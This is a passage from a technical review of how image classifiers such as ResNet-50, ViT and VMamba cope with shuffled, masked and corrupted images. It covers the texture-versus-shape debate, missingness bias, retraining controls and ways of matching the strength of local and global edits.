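Tao and colleagues also shuffled only some of the patches, so the results can be compared with those for masking. ViT-B/16 scored 61.8% when they blackened 128 of the 196 patches, but 52.6% when they moved 128, although no content was missing. The two edits had similar effects when applied to only a few patches. When the image was divided into quarters, moving two did less harm than blackening two, with scores of 77.7% and 69.2%. So a small patch in the wrong place can do more harm than a blackened one, probably because the model still processes it as evidence about that place.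 A misplaced quarter still shows large, recognisable parts of the object.

### Convolutional and state-space networks

Malik and colleagues shuffled patches in the same 5,000 fairly easy images they used for masking. Their comparison includes MambaVision, which combines attention with VMamba's kind of sequential processing. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Network | Unedited | Grid size 2 | Grid size 4 | Grid size 8 | Grid size 16 |
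|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.7 | 90.8 | 67.1 | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 97.8 | 96.7 | 93.1 | 69.4 | 8.0 |
| ViT-B | 97.5 | 95.2 | 87.9 | 55.5 | 5.0 |
| VMamba-B | 98.0 | 96.9 | 94.3 | 80.8 | 22.5 |
| MambaVision-B | 97.6 | 96.8 | 93.5 | 73.9 | 4.6 |
| Swin-B | 97.6 | 96.3 | 92.8 | 80.1 | 21.1 |

As in the masking test, whether convolutional networks do better than transformers depends on which convolutional network is tested. ResNet-50 did far worse than the other models, but ConvNeXt-B did better than ViT-B at every grid size.

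VMamba's score is the most surprising, because its design has no symmetry that would protect it. VMamba is a state-space model. In the basic form of such a model, each patch $x_t$ changes the internal state $h_t$ as follows:

$$h_t = \bar{A} h_{t-1} + \bar{B} x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

Starting from an empty state, the output at step $t$ is

$$y_t = \sum_{s \leq t} C \bar{A}^{\,t-s} \bar{B} x_s$$

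so the weight of a patch depends on how many steps earlier the model read it. A different order gives a different sum. Since VMamba nevertheless did best among the large models, its tolerance must come from the features it learned or from other parts of the design.

Malik and colleagues describe VMamba as generally more resilient than Swin, but its lead is small and doesn't hold for every model size. The smallest Swin beat the smallest VMamba at grid sizes 8 (76.6% against 73.7%) and 16 (25.8% against 15.5%). Swin's small tokens may partly explain its strength at grid size 16, the finest grid. About 73% of its 4-pixel tokens contain no patch border at that size, compared with none of ViT-B's tokens. But ConvNeXt begins with blocks of the same size as Swin's tokens and scored only 8.0%, so token size can't be the whole explanation.

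### Classification from a bag of local features

If a network can name a dog from nine jumbled pieces, it may not need the arrangement at all. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that cannot use it. Their BagNet is a variant of ResNet-50 that sees the image only through small windows and ignores where each window lies. Its score for a class $c$ has, in essence, the form

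$$f_c(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} h_c(x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the content of window $j$ and $h_c$ measures the evidence for the class inside it. This also makes the decision easy to trace, because each window makes a separate contribution to the score.

With 33-pixel windows, each covering about 2% of the image, BagNet ranked the correct class in its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel windows, it matched AlexNet. A classifier can therefore do well on ImageNet without using the overall arrangement of an object's parts, such as where a dog's head is relative to its body.

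Brendel and Bethge go further and suggest that deep networks improved on older bag-of-features methods mostly through better fine-tuning, rather than by making decisions in a qualitatively different way. BagNet's accuracy shows that local features are sufficient for a certain level of performance. That alone can't establish the broader claim, because an ordinary ResNet-50 has access to the whole image and could reach a similar score in a different way.

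Shuffling gives some indirect evidence about whether ordinary networks behave like bag-of-features models. Moving the cells doesn't affect a pure bag-of-features model, which loses only the windows that a cut crosses. An ordinary network that behaves this way should tolerate coarse grids and fail once the cells become smaller than its features. The standard ResNet-50 fits this pattern fairly well. Its high score at grid size 3 shows that it can manage without the overall layout, and its collapse at grid size 6 would be expected of a model that uses features of about 33 pixels. But a model that depends on long contours could produce a similar curve, so this evidence is not conclusive.

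### The dispute over texture and shape

In the same year, Geirhos and colleagues made a related claim, that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. Their cue-conflict test uses a style-transfer program to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a boat with the surface of a chair. The shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, among those that name one of the two objects:

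$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People mostly chose the shape, and the convolutional networks mostly chose the texture.

A higher shape bias doesn't make a network more robust in general. Naseer and colleagues raised the shape bias of DeiT-S to 0.93, about the human level, by training it on Stylized ImageNet. The resulting model had an accuracy of only 52.5% on ordinary ImageNet images and a mean corruption error of 84.0, compared with 54.6 for the usual DeiT-S. Training without data augmentation may explain part of the poor results.

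Burgert and colleagues object to the cue-conflict test itself on three grounds:

- The "texture" taken from an object also carries its colours and some of its contours.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object, so it occupies more of the image than the shape does.
- The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have directed them towards shape.

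They also distinguish preference from reliance. A conflict test measures which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, not how well it would do without one of them. A network could follow the texture whenever it is present and still recognise the object well without it. They therefore suppress one kind of cue at a time and measure the loss of accuracy.

### The suppression experiment of 2025

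The test set contained 800 images, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories such as dog, bird and airplane. Twenty participants saw each image once, in one of five versions, so that four people judged every version of every image. The versions were:

- the original
- a shuffle at grid size 3, meant to remove global shape
- a shuffle at grid size 6, meant to remove local shape as well
- a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves edges, to weaken texture
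- a grey version, to remove colour

Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. Participants chose from an alphabetical grid of words, which avoided the problem with the icons. They could also answer "not clear".

To score the networks, the researchers summed the probabilities of all ImageNet classes in a category and counted an answer as correct only if the sum exceeded 50%. The table shows relative accuracies in percent. "Modern" refers to the same ResNet-50 architecture trained with a newer recipe, and ConvNeXtV2 is a successor to ConvNeXt.

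| | Accuracy on originals | Grid size 3 | Grid size 6 | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 95.4 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern | 93.1 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.0 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 85.6 | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 92.9 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
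| DeiT | 93.2 | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 93.6 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy with smoothed texture and 28% with patches shuffled at grid size 6. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. They suggest that this reliance may have looked like a preference for texture in the cue-conflict test.

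The strongest result is that a new training recipe raised ResNet-50's score at grid size 6 from 28% to 62%, almost the ViT's level, without changing the architecture. A convolutional network's fragility under shuffling therefore depends at least partly on how it is trained.

The gap between people and the best networks depends partly on the scoring rule. The 50% threshold counts a correct answer as wrong if the network gives it a lower probability. When the category with the highest probability counted as the answer instead, ConvNeXtV2 scored 74.8% at grid size 6, close to the human 76.3%. The standard ResNet-50 rose only to 36.1%, so it was far below people under either rule.

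### Why texture and shape are hard to compare

The 28% and the 80% come from edits of different strength. Burgert and colleagues scored how much fine detail (texture) and edge structure (shape) remained after each edit, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling at grid size 6 removed most of the measured shape, leaving a shape score of 0.18 and the full texture score of 1. The bilateral filter removed only about half of the measured texture, leaving a texture score of 0.52 and a shape score of 0.80. A stronger filter might well have lowered the network's performance more.

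Both shape measures compare the two images at the same positions, so they drop whenever a cell moves, even if its contours are intact. They can't show that one grid size removes global shape and another removes local shape. The texture measures cannot exceed 1 by definition, so they can't show fine detail added by the seams.

The researchers mainly picked the validation images that a pretrained ResNet-50 classified most confidently, adding others by hand where a category had too few. A network that starts with a large margin can lose a lot of evidence before its answer changes, so this set is easier for networks than ordinary photographs would be, perhaps especially for other ResNets.

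A second analysis, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes, supports this concern. A ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed and 24% when patches were shuffled at grid size 6. Telling 1,000 classes apart is also harder than choosing among 16 categories, so the selection of images may explain only part of the larger loss. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more than smoothing did, both on average and in 88% of the classes. The exceptions included corn, zebra, guacamole, spider's web and stone wall. Most of these have a pattern that repeats over a large area, so a small cell still shows it.

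Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repeated patterns and fine surface detail, and local shape as the contours of parts. A dog's eye with the fur around it contains both. A bag-of-features model that depended on such pieces would fail at grid size 6, where shuffling leaves only 3% of 33-pixel windows intact, even though it would not use the dog's overall shape. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that these networks use only very fine texture, but it is compatible with the broader claim that they classify images from local evidence.

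Two further tests by Burgert and colleagues help to narrow down the cause. In one, they rotated each cell in place, which breaks contours but leaves the cells where they were. The results were much like those from shuffling, so broken local structure probably matters more than the cells' new positions. In the other, they combined two edits, and networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour. This agrees with the main result, but the test uses the same edits, which differ in strength.

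### Training recipes and other kinds of images

CutMix may be one reason the ResNet-50 trained with the newer recipe did better than the other. This augmentation pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels accordingly. A network trained this way has to recognise objects from fragments beside unrelated content, as it must with a shuffled image.

The training settings listed by Burgert and colleagues fit this idea. The four networks trained without CutMix (the standard ResNet-50, EfficientNet, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV3) kept between 22% and 42% of their accuracy at grid size 6. Leaving aside CLIP, whose training differs in many other ways, the seven networks trained with CutMix kept between 44% and 73%. The gap between the two groups is small, and the networks also differ in design, size and length of training. The researchers compiled the settings from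 several sources and can't guarantee that every entry is correct. They suggest that architecture may explain why EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 stayed so fragile, but the lack of CutMix is at least as plausible an explanation. They also acknowledge that similarities between augmentation and test may have affected the results.

The type of image matters as well. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on medical images and on aerial or satellite images, with five datasets of each kind. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0:

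$$\frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Shuffling did less harm to performance on medical and aerial images than on everyday photographs. Medical models generally depended more on colour, and models for aerial images more on texture. Relying on texture makes sense for classes such as farmland, because a shuffled field still looks much like a field. A score on shuffled ImageNet images therefore doesn't predict how the same architecture will perform on other kinds of images.

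### Tolerating a shuffle and ignoring the arrangement

A network can classify shuffled images accurately for two reasons. It may use the arrangement of the parts when it is available and rely on the parts alone when it isn't, as people presumably do. Or it may never use the arrangement, like BagNet.

For this reason, some researchers treat a lower score as better. In *Random Mask*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2020) permanently removed randomly chosen units from the early layers of convolutional networks before training. Each filter then responds only at some positions, so it can miss a feature that has moved. These networks were consistently less accurate than ordinary networks on shuffled images, even though both had classified the originals correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that their networks detect spatial structure, while ordinary networks mostly check whether a feature is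 present. The lower score alone doesn't prove that, since a network can also fail on a shuffled image because the edit is unfamiliar.

Tao and colleagues tested more directly whether a classifier distinguishes the right arrangement from the wrong ones. They cut each ImageNet validation image into quarters, produced all 24 possible arrangements, and recorded which one received the most confident prediction. Random choice would pick the original about 4% of the time. ViT-B/16 was most confident on the original for 12.8% of the images, so the arrangement had some influence, but a shuffled version usually scored higher. The model's prediction on the highest-scoring arrangement was correct for 79.0% of the images, close to its normal accuracy.

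ResNet-50 selected the original for only 59 of 50,000 images (0.12%). A network insensitive to the arrangement should score near chance, about 4%, and one that used the arrangement should score higher. The result is therefore hard to explain, and a fault in the procedure is possible. A more basic limit of the test is that confidence measures how strongly the evidence favours a class, and ordinary classifier training does not require it to be highest for natural pictures.

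A cleaner test would keep the parts constant so that only their arrangement determines the correct answer. One kind of visual anagram does this with a set of pieces that shows one object in one order and a different object in another. If a model ignores the arrangement, then $f(x) = f(\pi(x))$, so it must give both pictures the same answer and can be right about at most one. A model that names both objects correctly must have used the way the pieces fit together, including any contours that cross their borders.

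## Separating lost evidence from artefacts of the edit

A classifier may fail on a masked or shuffled photograph because the edit removed evidence it needed, added something misleading, such as a strong edge, or produced a picture unlike those in its training data. Accuracy falls in all three cases. When Naseer and colleagues placed a smaller but complete picture in the corner of a black canvas, their ResNet-50 scored only 5.4%, so accuracy can drop sharply even when no part of the object is missing.

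As a rough model, the drop in accuracy is

$$D = L + S + U$$

where $L$ comes from lost evidence, $S$ from misleading signals that the edit adds and $U$ from the unfamiliarity of the result. In a real network these effects interact and won't add up exactly. Still, the sum shows what a good control has to do, which is to change one term and leave the other two roughly as they were.

### How much edge an edit adds

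Shuffling a 224-pixel image at grid size $g$ takes $g-1$ vertical and $g-1$ horizontal cuts, each 224 pixels long. The total seam length is therefore

$$2(g-1) \times 224$$

pixels. The table also gives the share of pixels that touch a cut and the share of 7-pixel windows that a cut crosses. Seven pixels is the width of the filters in ResNet-50's first layer.

| Grid size | Seam length | Pixels touching a cut | 7-pixel windows crossed by a cut |
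|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 896 pixels | 3.5% | 11% |
| 6 | 2,240 pixels | 8.7% | 26% |
| 14 | 5,824 pixels | 22% | 59% |

These lengths are slight overestimates, because a random shuffle leaves a few neighbouring cells joined. At grid size 3, one pair stays joined on average, which removes about 75 pixels of seam.

Seams and broken features increase together. Between grid sizes 3 and 6, the seams become two and a half times as long, while the share of 33-pixel windows that stay whole falls from 44% to 3%. Either change could explain why a standard ResNet-50's accuracy collapses between these two grids, and the accuracy curve alone doesn't show which is responsible.

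The layout of a mask also affects how much seam it creates. Forty-nine patches of 16×16 pixels cover a quarter of a 224×224 image. Arranged as one 7×7 block away from the image border, they create 448 pixels of seam, but scattered at random they create about 2,200. The extra seam may affect the results. In one example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), removing pixels at random changed the classifications more than removing them in order of importance, which should do at least as much harm. The book attributes this to the scattered holes adding information of their own, which confused the model.

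Length is only a crude measure, since two pieces of blue sky can meet without a visible edge. A better one compares the jumps in pixel value across the cuts before and after the shuffle:

$$E = \sum_{(p,q)} \Big( |x'_p - x'_q| - |x_p - x_q| \Big)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are pixels that face each other across a cut. Different shuffles of one photograph contain the same pieces but have different values of $E$. If the model fails more often on shuffles with a high $E$, the seams are probably part of the cause.

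### Controls for the added edges

Cutting an image along the grid and leaving the cells in place changes nothing, so a control for seams has to make the cuts visible. One way is to draw thin grey lines along the grid on both the intact and the shuffled image. If the lines barely affect the intact image, regular edges alone can't explain the failure on the shuffled one. The control is imperfect because real seams vary in contrast, and at grid size 14 even one-pixel lines cover 11% of the picture. Burgert and colleagues rotate each cell in place, which creates more realistic seams but also breaks contours, so it can't separate the effects of seams from those of broken contours.

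Blurring the seams has a similar drawback. Suppose the software blends the two sides of each cut over a band 4 pixels wide. The bands cover 7% of the image at grid size 3 but 41% at grid size 14, where the blur is itself a substantial corruption. Applying the same blur to the same bands of the unshuffled image shows how much harm the blur does.

The usual alternative to masking with a hard-edged square is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the hole with plausible content. This removes most of the seam, but the model may redraw what was masked, such as an eye, so that little evidence is lost, or it may invent a new object. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, guard against both when they replace the surroundings of dogs in synthetic photographs. Two segmentation models must agree closely on the dog's outline. An inpainting model then produces three versions of an empty background,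 and they use the one with the lowest animal-detection confidence, provided it is below 20%. They also soften the outline of the pasted dog. They rejected 7.2% of the automatically built images for damage to the dog, leftovers of the old background, poor outlines or visible artefacts.

Wang and Lu also use a sham edit, perhaps the most useful control here. It applies the whole editing procedure but preserves the kind of evidence under study. If the real edit replaces a lake behind a bird with a forest, the sham edit replaces it with another lake. For a small patch, the equivalent is to cover the dog's eye with an eye from another dog of the same breed. This still leaves a seam and pasted pixels but keeps the evidence for the class, so a failure on the sham edit can't be due to a missing eye.

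### Missingness bias

To a network, a black square is a black object with sharp corners, not missing information. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls the resulting errors missingness bias. In its experiments, blacking out pixels shifted the models' answers towards unrelated classes, disrupted individual predictions and kept the models from making full use of the parts still visible. The last effect matters most for masking tests, because if a model scores 40% with half of each image black, the visible halves may still contain enough evidence for a much higher score.

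A model's wrong answers can help distinguish lost evidence from artefacts of the edit. If an edit hides the detail that identifies a dog's breed, the model should tend to confuse the dog with similar breeds. If adding black squares to photographs of dogs, boats and teapots shifts the model's answers towards the same few classes, the squares themselves are probably causing the errors.

A convolutional network can't avoid this problem easily, because its filters need a value at every position. A vision transformer can process any number of tokens, so a researcher can simply delete the tokens of the masked region. The remaining tokens keep their position embeddings. If $D$ is the set of deleted tokens, the attention weights in the first layer become

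$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{m \in D} a_{im}}$$

for every remaining token $j$. The visible tokens keep their weights relative to one another and share out what the masked ones would have received. Suppose a token attends equally to all 196 patches. With 98 of them blackened, half of its average consists of information about black squares. With the same 98 deleted, the average contains only visible content.

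*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports that deleting tokens substantially reduces the bias. But comparing a convolutional network given black pixels with a transformer given deleted tokens changes both the network and the edit. Running one transformer on the same mask twice, once with black patches and once with the tokens deleted, is a cleaner comparison. The visible patches are identical, so any difference in accuracy comes from how the masked patches were removed. The same comparison could show whether the masked autoencoder scores low in *Growing to See* because painted-over patches are unfamiliar to it.

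Deletion also has limits. It works cleanly only when a mask covers whole tokens, and a shorter sequence may be out of distribution for a classifier trained only on complete images.

The bias also affects tools that use masks to explain a model's answers. LIME, a common one, makes many copies of an image with random combinations of regions hidden. It records the score of the predicted class for each copy and fits a linear formula

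$$f \approx b + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The weight $w_i$ then serves as the importance of the region. If every hidden region lowered the score by the same extra amount $c$, every weight would rise by $c$ and the ranking would survive. The damage in practice was worse than that. With blacked-out pixels, LIME's explanations were inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones. A likely reason is that the effect of one black region depends on which others are black, which a linear formula can't represent.

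### Choosing the fill

No fill is neutral for every picture. A black square on a black cat's fur changes hardly any pixels, and mean grey has the same problem with an elephant or a road. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that replacing pixels with a fixed value doesn't necessarily remove information, and that a model may base its answer on the pattern of the mask. For example, a mask that exactly follows a dog's outline hides the fur but leaves the dog's shape visible.

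The book suggests inpainting and blurring as good candidates for erasing information, although blurring leaves some evidence in place. It notes that the field has not agreed on a best method. Wang and Lu replace the background with a real one and use the average colour only as a secondary check. They avoid blackening and blurring the background because the classifier would not have been trained on such images.

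Using several fills reveals whether the fill matters. If $D_k$ is the drop with fill $k$, and $A_k$ is the part of it due to side effects, then

$$D_k = L + A_k, \qquad D_1 - D_2 = A_1 - A_2$$

as long as both fills remove the same evidence. A large difference between two fills shows that at least one has strong side effects. A small difference is weaker evidence, because black and grey squares have identical outlines and could mislead the model equally. Agreement between a grey square and an inpainted one is more convincing, since the two have less in common.

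### Retraining on edited images

Edited images are largely no longer unfamiliar to a network that has also trained on them. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a procedure that uses such training, called remove-and-retrain, to test methods that rank pixels by importance. It replaces the top-ranked pixels in all training and test images with a fixed value, trains a network from scratch on the edited training images and measures its accuracy on the edited test images. Because the fill and its edges are present throughout training, the network can learn to ignore them.

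This gives three accuracies to compare. Let $A$ be the original network's accuracy on intact images, $B$ its accuracy on edited images and $C$ the retrained network's accuracy on edited images. Then

$$A - B = (A - C) + (C - B)$$

The difference $A - C$ estimates how much useful information the edit destroyed, at least for a network of this type and a training set of this size. It doesn't measure what the original network relied on. Suppose the original network recognises dogs only by their eyes. A new network trained with the eyes masked in every image will learn to use the ears, so $C$ may be almost as high as $A$ even though the edit removed the only feature the original network used.

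For the same reason, $C - B$ reflects evidence that the original network never learned to use, as well as side effects such as unfamiliarity and misleading edges.

The choice of pixels can also distort the result if it reveals the prediction of the network that selected them, as it probably did in Carter and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. Random masks avoid this problem.

*Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* shows how much information can survive an edit. The task is to identify which of four image generators produced a picture, so guessing scores 25%. Each generator made 4,000 pictures from the same 1,000 prompts, which name the ImageNet classes. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the pictures for 800 classes and tested them on the 3,200 pictures for the other 200. They trained a separate network on pictures with shuffled patches for each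 patch size.

| Training and test pictures | Accuracy | Errors in 3,200 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100.00% | 0 |
| Shuffled, 32-pixel patches | 99.43% | about 18 |
| Shuffled, 16-pixel patches | 97.02% | about 95 |
| Shuffled, 8-pixel patches | 92.49% | about 240 |

Dividing a 224-pixel input into 8-pixel patches gives a grid size of 28 and more than 12,000 pixels of seam. At that grid size, Tao and colleagues' ViT-B/16, trained on ordinary photographs, classified only 0.8% of ImageNet images correctly. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the retrained networks show that a network can classify images accurately despite thousands of pixels of seam if it has trained on such images.

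These scores don't show whether the network trained on intact pictures used their layout. Another experiment in the same study illustrates the difference between the information available to a network and the information it uses. The researchers computed 225 statistics for each picture, in seven categories such as texture, colour and frequency. They trained a small network on all of them, and further networks on one category each. Finally, they tested the full network after shuffling one category's values among the test pictures and leaving the other categories unchanged.

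| Category | Accuracy with this category alone | Accuracy of the full network with this category scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 99.76% | 89.51% |
| Frequency | 99.67% | 99.31% |
| Colour | 93.28% | 96.36% |

The full network scored 99.84% before scrambling. Scrambling the frequency statistics lowered its score by only half a point, even though they were almost sufficient on their own. Scrambling colour lowered the score more, although colour was less informative alone. Retraining on frequency alone would therefore have given a wrong impression of what the full network relied on. Scrambling also has side effects, because it gives the network statistics that contradict each other.

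### Cues that spread through the network

Removing a cue from the image also differs from removing it inside the network. Wang and Lu tested how long a network's response to a cue remains tied to the cue's location. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on two datasets with misleading cues. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto land or water, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. UrbanCars shows city and country cars with a background and an extra object, each matching the type of car 95% of the time.

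For every image $x$ they made a reference $x_{\text{ref}}$ without the cue, for example the same bird in front of a forest instead of a lake. They ran the network on both. At one layer $l$, they took the run on the original image and replaced the internal values at the cue's location with those from the reference run. The network then completed its computation from there. They repeated this separately for every layer and scored the result as

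$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $z_c$ is the raw score of the class originally predicted and $z_c^{(l)}$ is that score after the replacement. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 8 in front of the lake and 5 in front of the forest. If a replacement in an early layer lowers it to 5.3, $W_l$ is 0.9, so nearly all of the lake's effect is gone. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers it only to 7.7, $W_l$ is 0.1.

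Wang and Lu define lock-in as $W_l$ staying at or below 0.2 for three consecutive layers. They also measure locality, the share of the difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's location.

| Dataset and network | Pairs with lock-in | Locality fell before lock-in | Median onset, as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 84.7% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 88.5% | 0.57 |
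| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 79.6% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 82.9% | 0.62 |

In most cases, the cue's influence had already spread elsewhere a little past the middle of the network. Neither sham edits nor replacing random regions of equal size reproduced this pattern. Enlarging the replaced region delayed lock-in but didn't eliminate it. The percentages cover only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the class score by at least 0.5, which were about half of the pairs that passed the quality checks.

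Some of the effect follows from the design. The standard ViT-B/16 classifies from the class token, which Wang and Lu never replace. Changing the patch tokens after the last layer therefore can't affect the output, so $W_l$ must end at zero. The ResNet-50 result is more surprising, because that network averages all positions before classifying and the background usually fills most of a Waterbirds picture. If $W_l$ is still below 0.2 at the last layer, more than 80% of the background's effect on the score must come from positions where the bird is.

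The paper's subtitle, which states that classifiers keep using visual cues after they are removed, is easy to misread. The cues were removed inside the network and remained in the input image throughout. $W_l$ uses removal from the input as the standard for measuring everything else. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a classifier keeps using an eye after a mask has covered it in the photograph.

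In masking tests, the edit should come before the first layer. Blanking part of a late feature map, or deleting tokens halfway through a transformer, can leave the answer unchanged even if it depends on the blanked region, because information from that region may already have spread to other positions. The side effects of an edit probably spread in the same way. A seam can affect positions far from the mask, so excluding the masked area from later layers may not remove the seam's effects.

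Wang and Lu also measure how far a corrected prediction remains from the prediction on a cue-free reference image, on a scale where 1 is the original distance and 0 is a perfect match. On Waterbirds, replacing the background in the input left a residual of 0.36. The residual would have been 0 if the edited image had been the reference, so the two images presumably had different backgrounds. In that case, two reasonable ways of removing the same cue can lead to noticeably different predictions.

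The paper's own correction method, Evidence Reset, rewrites the cue's internal values in a middle layer and leaves a residual of only 0.14. It also raises accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background to 93.8%, compared with 85.7% for editing the input. But its training used the correct labels, so part of the gain may not come from removing the cue. A later test with accurate masks gives 85.4% for what appears to be the same setting, so these accuracies need confirmation.

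### A protocol for local edits

A careful test pairs each mask on the object with a mask of the same size and fill on the background of the same image. The invented figures below illustrate how to read the results. They are fooling rates in percent for a mask that covers 2% of the image.

| Fill | On the object | On the background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Mean grey | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
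| Blurred copy | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Inpainted | 5.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The black mask causes errors almost twice as often as the blurred one, but much of that gap also appears on the background, where the mask hides little evidence. The differences between object and background are more consistent across fills, and they suggest that losing part of the object accounts for roughly 4 or 5 points. The blurred copy gives the smallest difference, as expected, because it leaves some evidence in place. This reasoning assumes that the side effects are equally strong on the object and the background, and that the background isn't itself evidence. The second assumption fails for a dataset like Waterbirds, where the sham edit is a better control.

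The grid also needs several offsets, because its alignment with a transformer's tokens can change the result. A 16-pixel mask can take 256 positions relative to a 16-pixel token grid. It covers exactly one token in one of those positions, and touches 3.75 tokens on average across all of them. A few random offsets, the same for every model, are enough to show whether the ranking of the models depends on alignment. For shuffling, the same check can be done by moving the cuts by a few pixels and using several permutations per image.

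The researcher should fix the masks, fills and offsets before looking at any model's answers, as Wang and Lu did with their edited images. Otherwise the researcher may be tempted to drop edits that give awkward results. Before the main analysis, Wang and Lu also inspected 100 random pairs for each dataset and type of edit, looking for damaged objects, visible seams, remnants of the cue and new objects. They revised the procedure if more than 5% of the pairs failed. A sample of 100 is large enough to catch serious faults, since a procedure that spoils one image in ten would pass this check only about 6% of the time.

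People should also check that the original label still holds. They see only the edited image, choose from the same categories as the model and can answer that they can't tell. If most of them no longer recognise the dog, or name a pasted object instead, a wrong answer from the model is little evidence of poor robustness. The check matters for shuffled images too, because people kept only about 76% of their accuracy at grid size 6 in Burgert and colleagues' experiment. It is useful to report the model's accuracy both on all edited images and on those that people could still recognise, because the second set leaves out the images the edit damaged most.

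The check doesn't work for every task. When people were asked which of two generators had made an intact picture, they were right only 62.61% of the time, while ResNet-50 averaged 99.99%. Shuffling a generated picture doesn't change which generator made it, so the label stays correct whether or not people can identify the generator.

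## Local and global corruptions compared

A black square over a dog's eye and a light fog over the whole photograph both damage the image, but there is no obvious scale for comparing their severity. Whether a model tolerates local damage better than global damage therefore depends on how the researcher matched the severity of the two. The few studies that tested the same models on both suggest that a good score on whole-image corruptions does not reliably predict how well a model performs on images with masked or shuffled patches.

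### What equal strength can mean

The Euclidean size of an edit is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Take a 224×224 image with values from 0 to 1, and change every pixel of one 16×16 patch by the full range, from black to white. A uniform change of $a$ at every pixel of the image has the same Euclidean size if

$$\sqrt{50{,}176}\; a = \sqrt{256} \cdot 1, \qquad a = \frac{16}{224} = \frac{1}{14} \approx 0.071$$

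On the usual scale from 0 to 255, that is about 18 steps. In general, the matching global change is the local change multiplied by the square root of the coverage. Few real edits change pixels by the full range. For example, painting a mid-grey patch black changes its pixels by half the range, so the matching global change is 9 steps.

Euclidean size is one convention among several, and the choice makes a large difference:

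| Quantity held equal | Global change that matches the black-to-white patch |
|---|---|
| Largest change at any pixel | 255 steps |
| Euclidean size | 18 steps |
| Average change per pixel | 1.3 steps |

Local and global corruptions can also be compared at equal coverage, though not when the global one alters every pixel, as fog does. A researcher can scatter 256 altered pixels over the whole image, much like the impulse noise in ImageNet-C, to match the coverage of a solid 16×16 patch. If each altered pixel changes by the full range, the two corruptions also have the same Euclidean size. In a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, the solid patch alters one token if it is aligned with the grid, while the scattered pixels alter about 143 of the 196 tokens.

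Neither number measures how visible an edit is. Brightening a photograph by 18 steps leaves it looking almost normal, while randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 18 steps produces obvious grain. Swapping one patch of gravel for another can change the pixels a lot without anyone noticing. To match two edits by visibility, a researcher would have to show them to people and adjust their strengths until viewers spotted both equally often.

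### Measuring an edit by its distance from other classes

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that accounts for how an edit affects an image's meaning. "Anisotropy" means that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. "Locality" means that the same change can be more or less threatening depending on the image it is applied to, and doesn't refer to regions within an image.

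The measure, projected displacement, asks how far an edit moves an image towards images of other classes. If $\delta$ is the change in pixel values and $\tilde{x}$ is a training image from another class, the threat is

$$d(x, \delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u \rangle, 0)}{\frac{1}{2}\|\tilde{x} - x\|}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{x} - x}{\|\tilde{x} - x\|}$$

The maximum is over 50 representative training images from each of the other classes. Moving an image halfway to one of them in a straight line gives a threat of at least 1, and moving it all the way gives at least 2.

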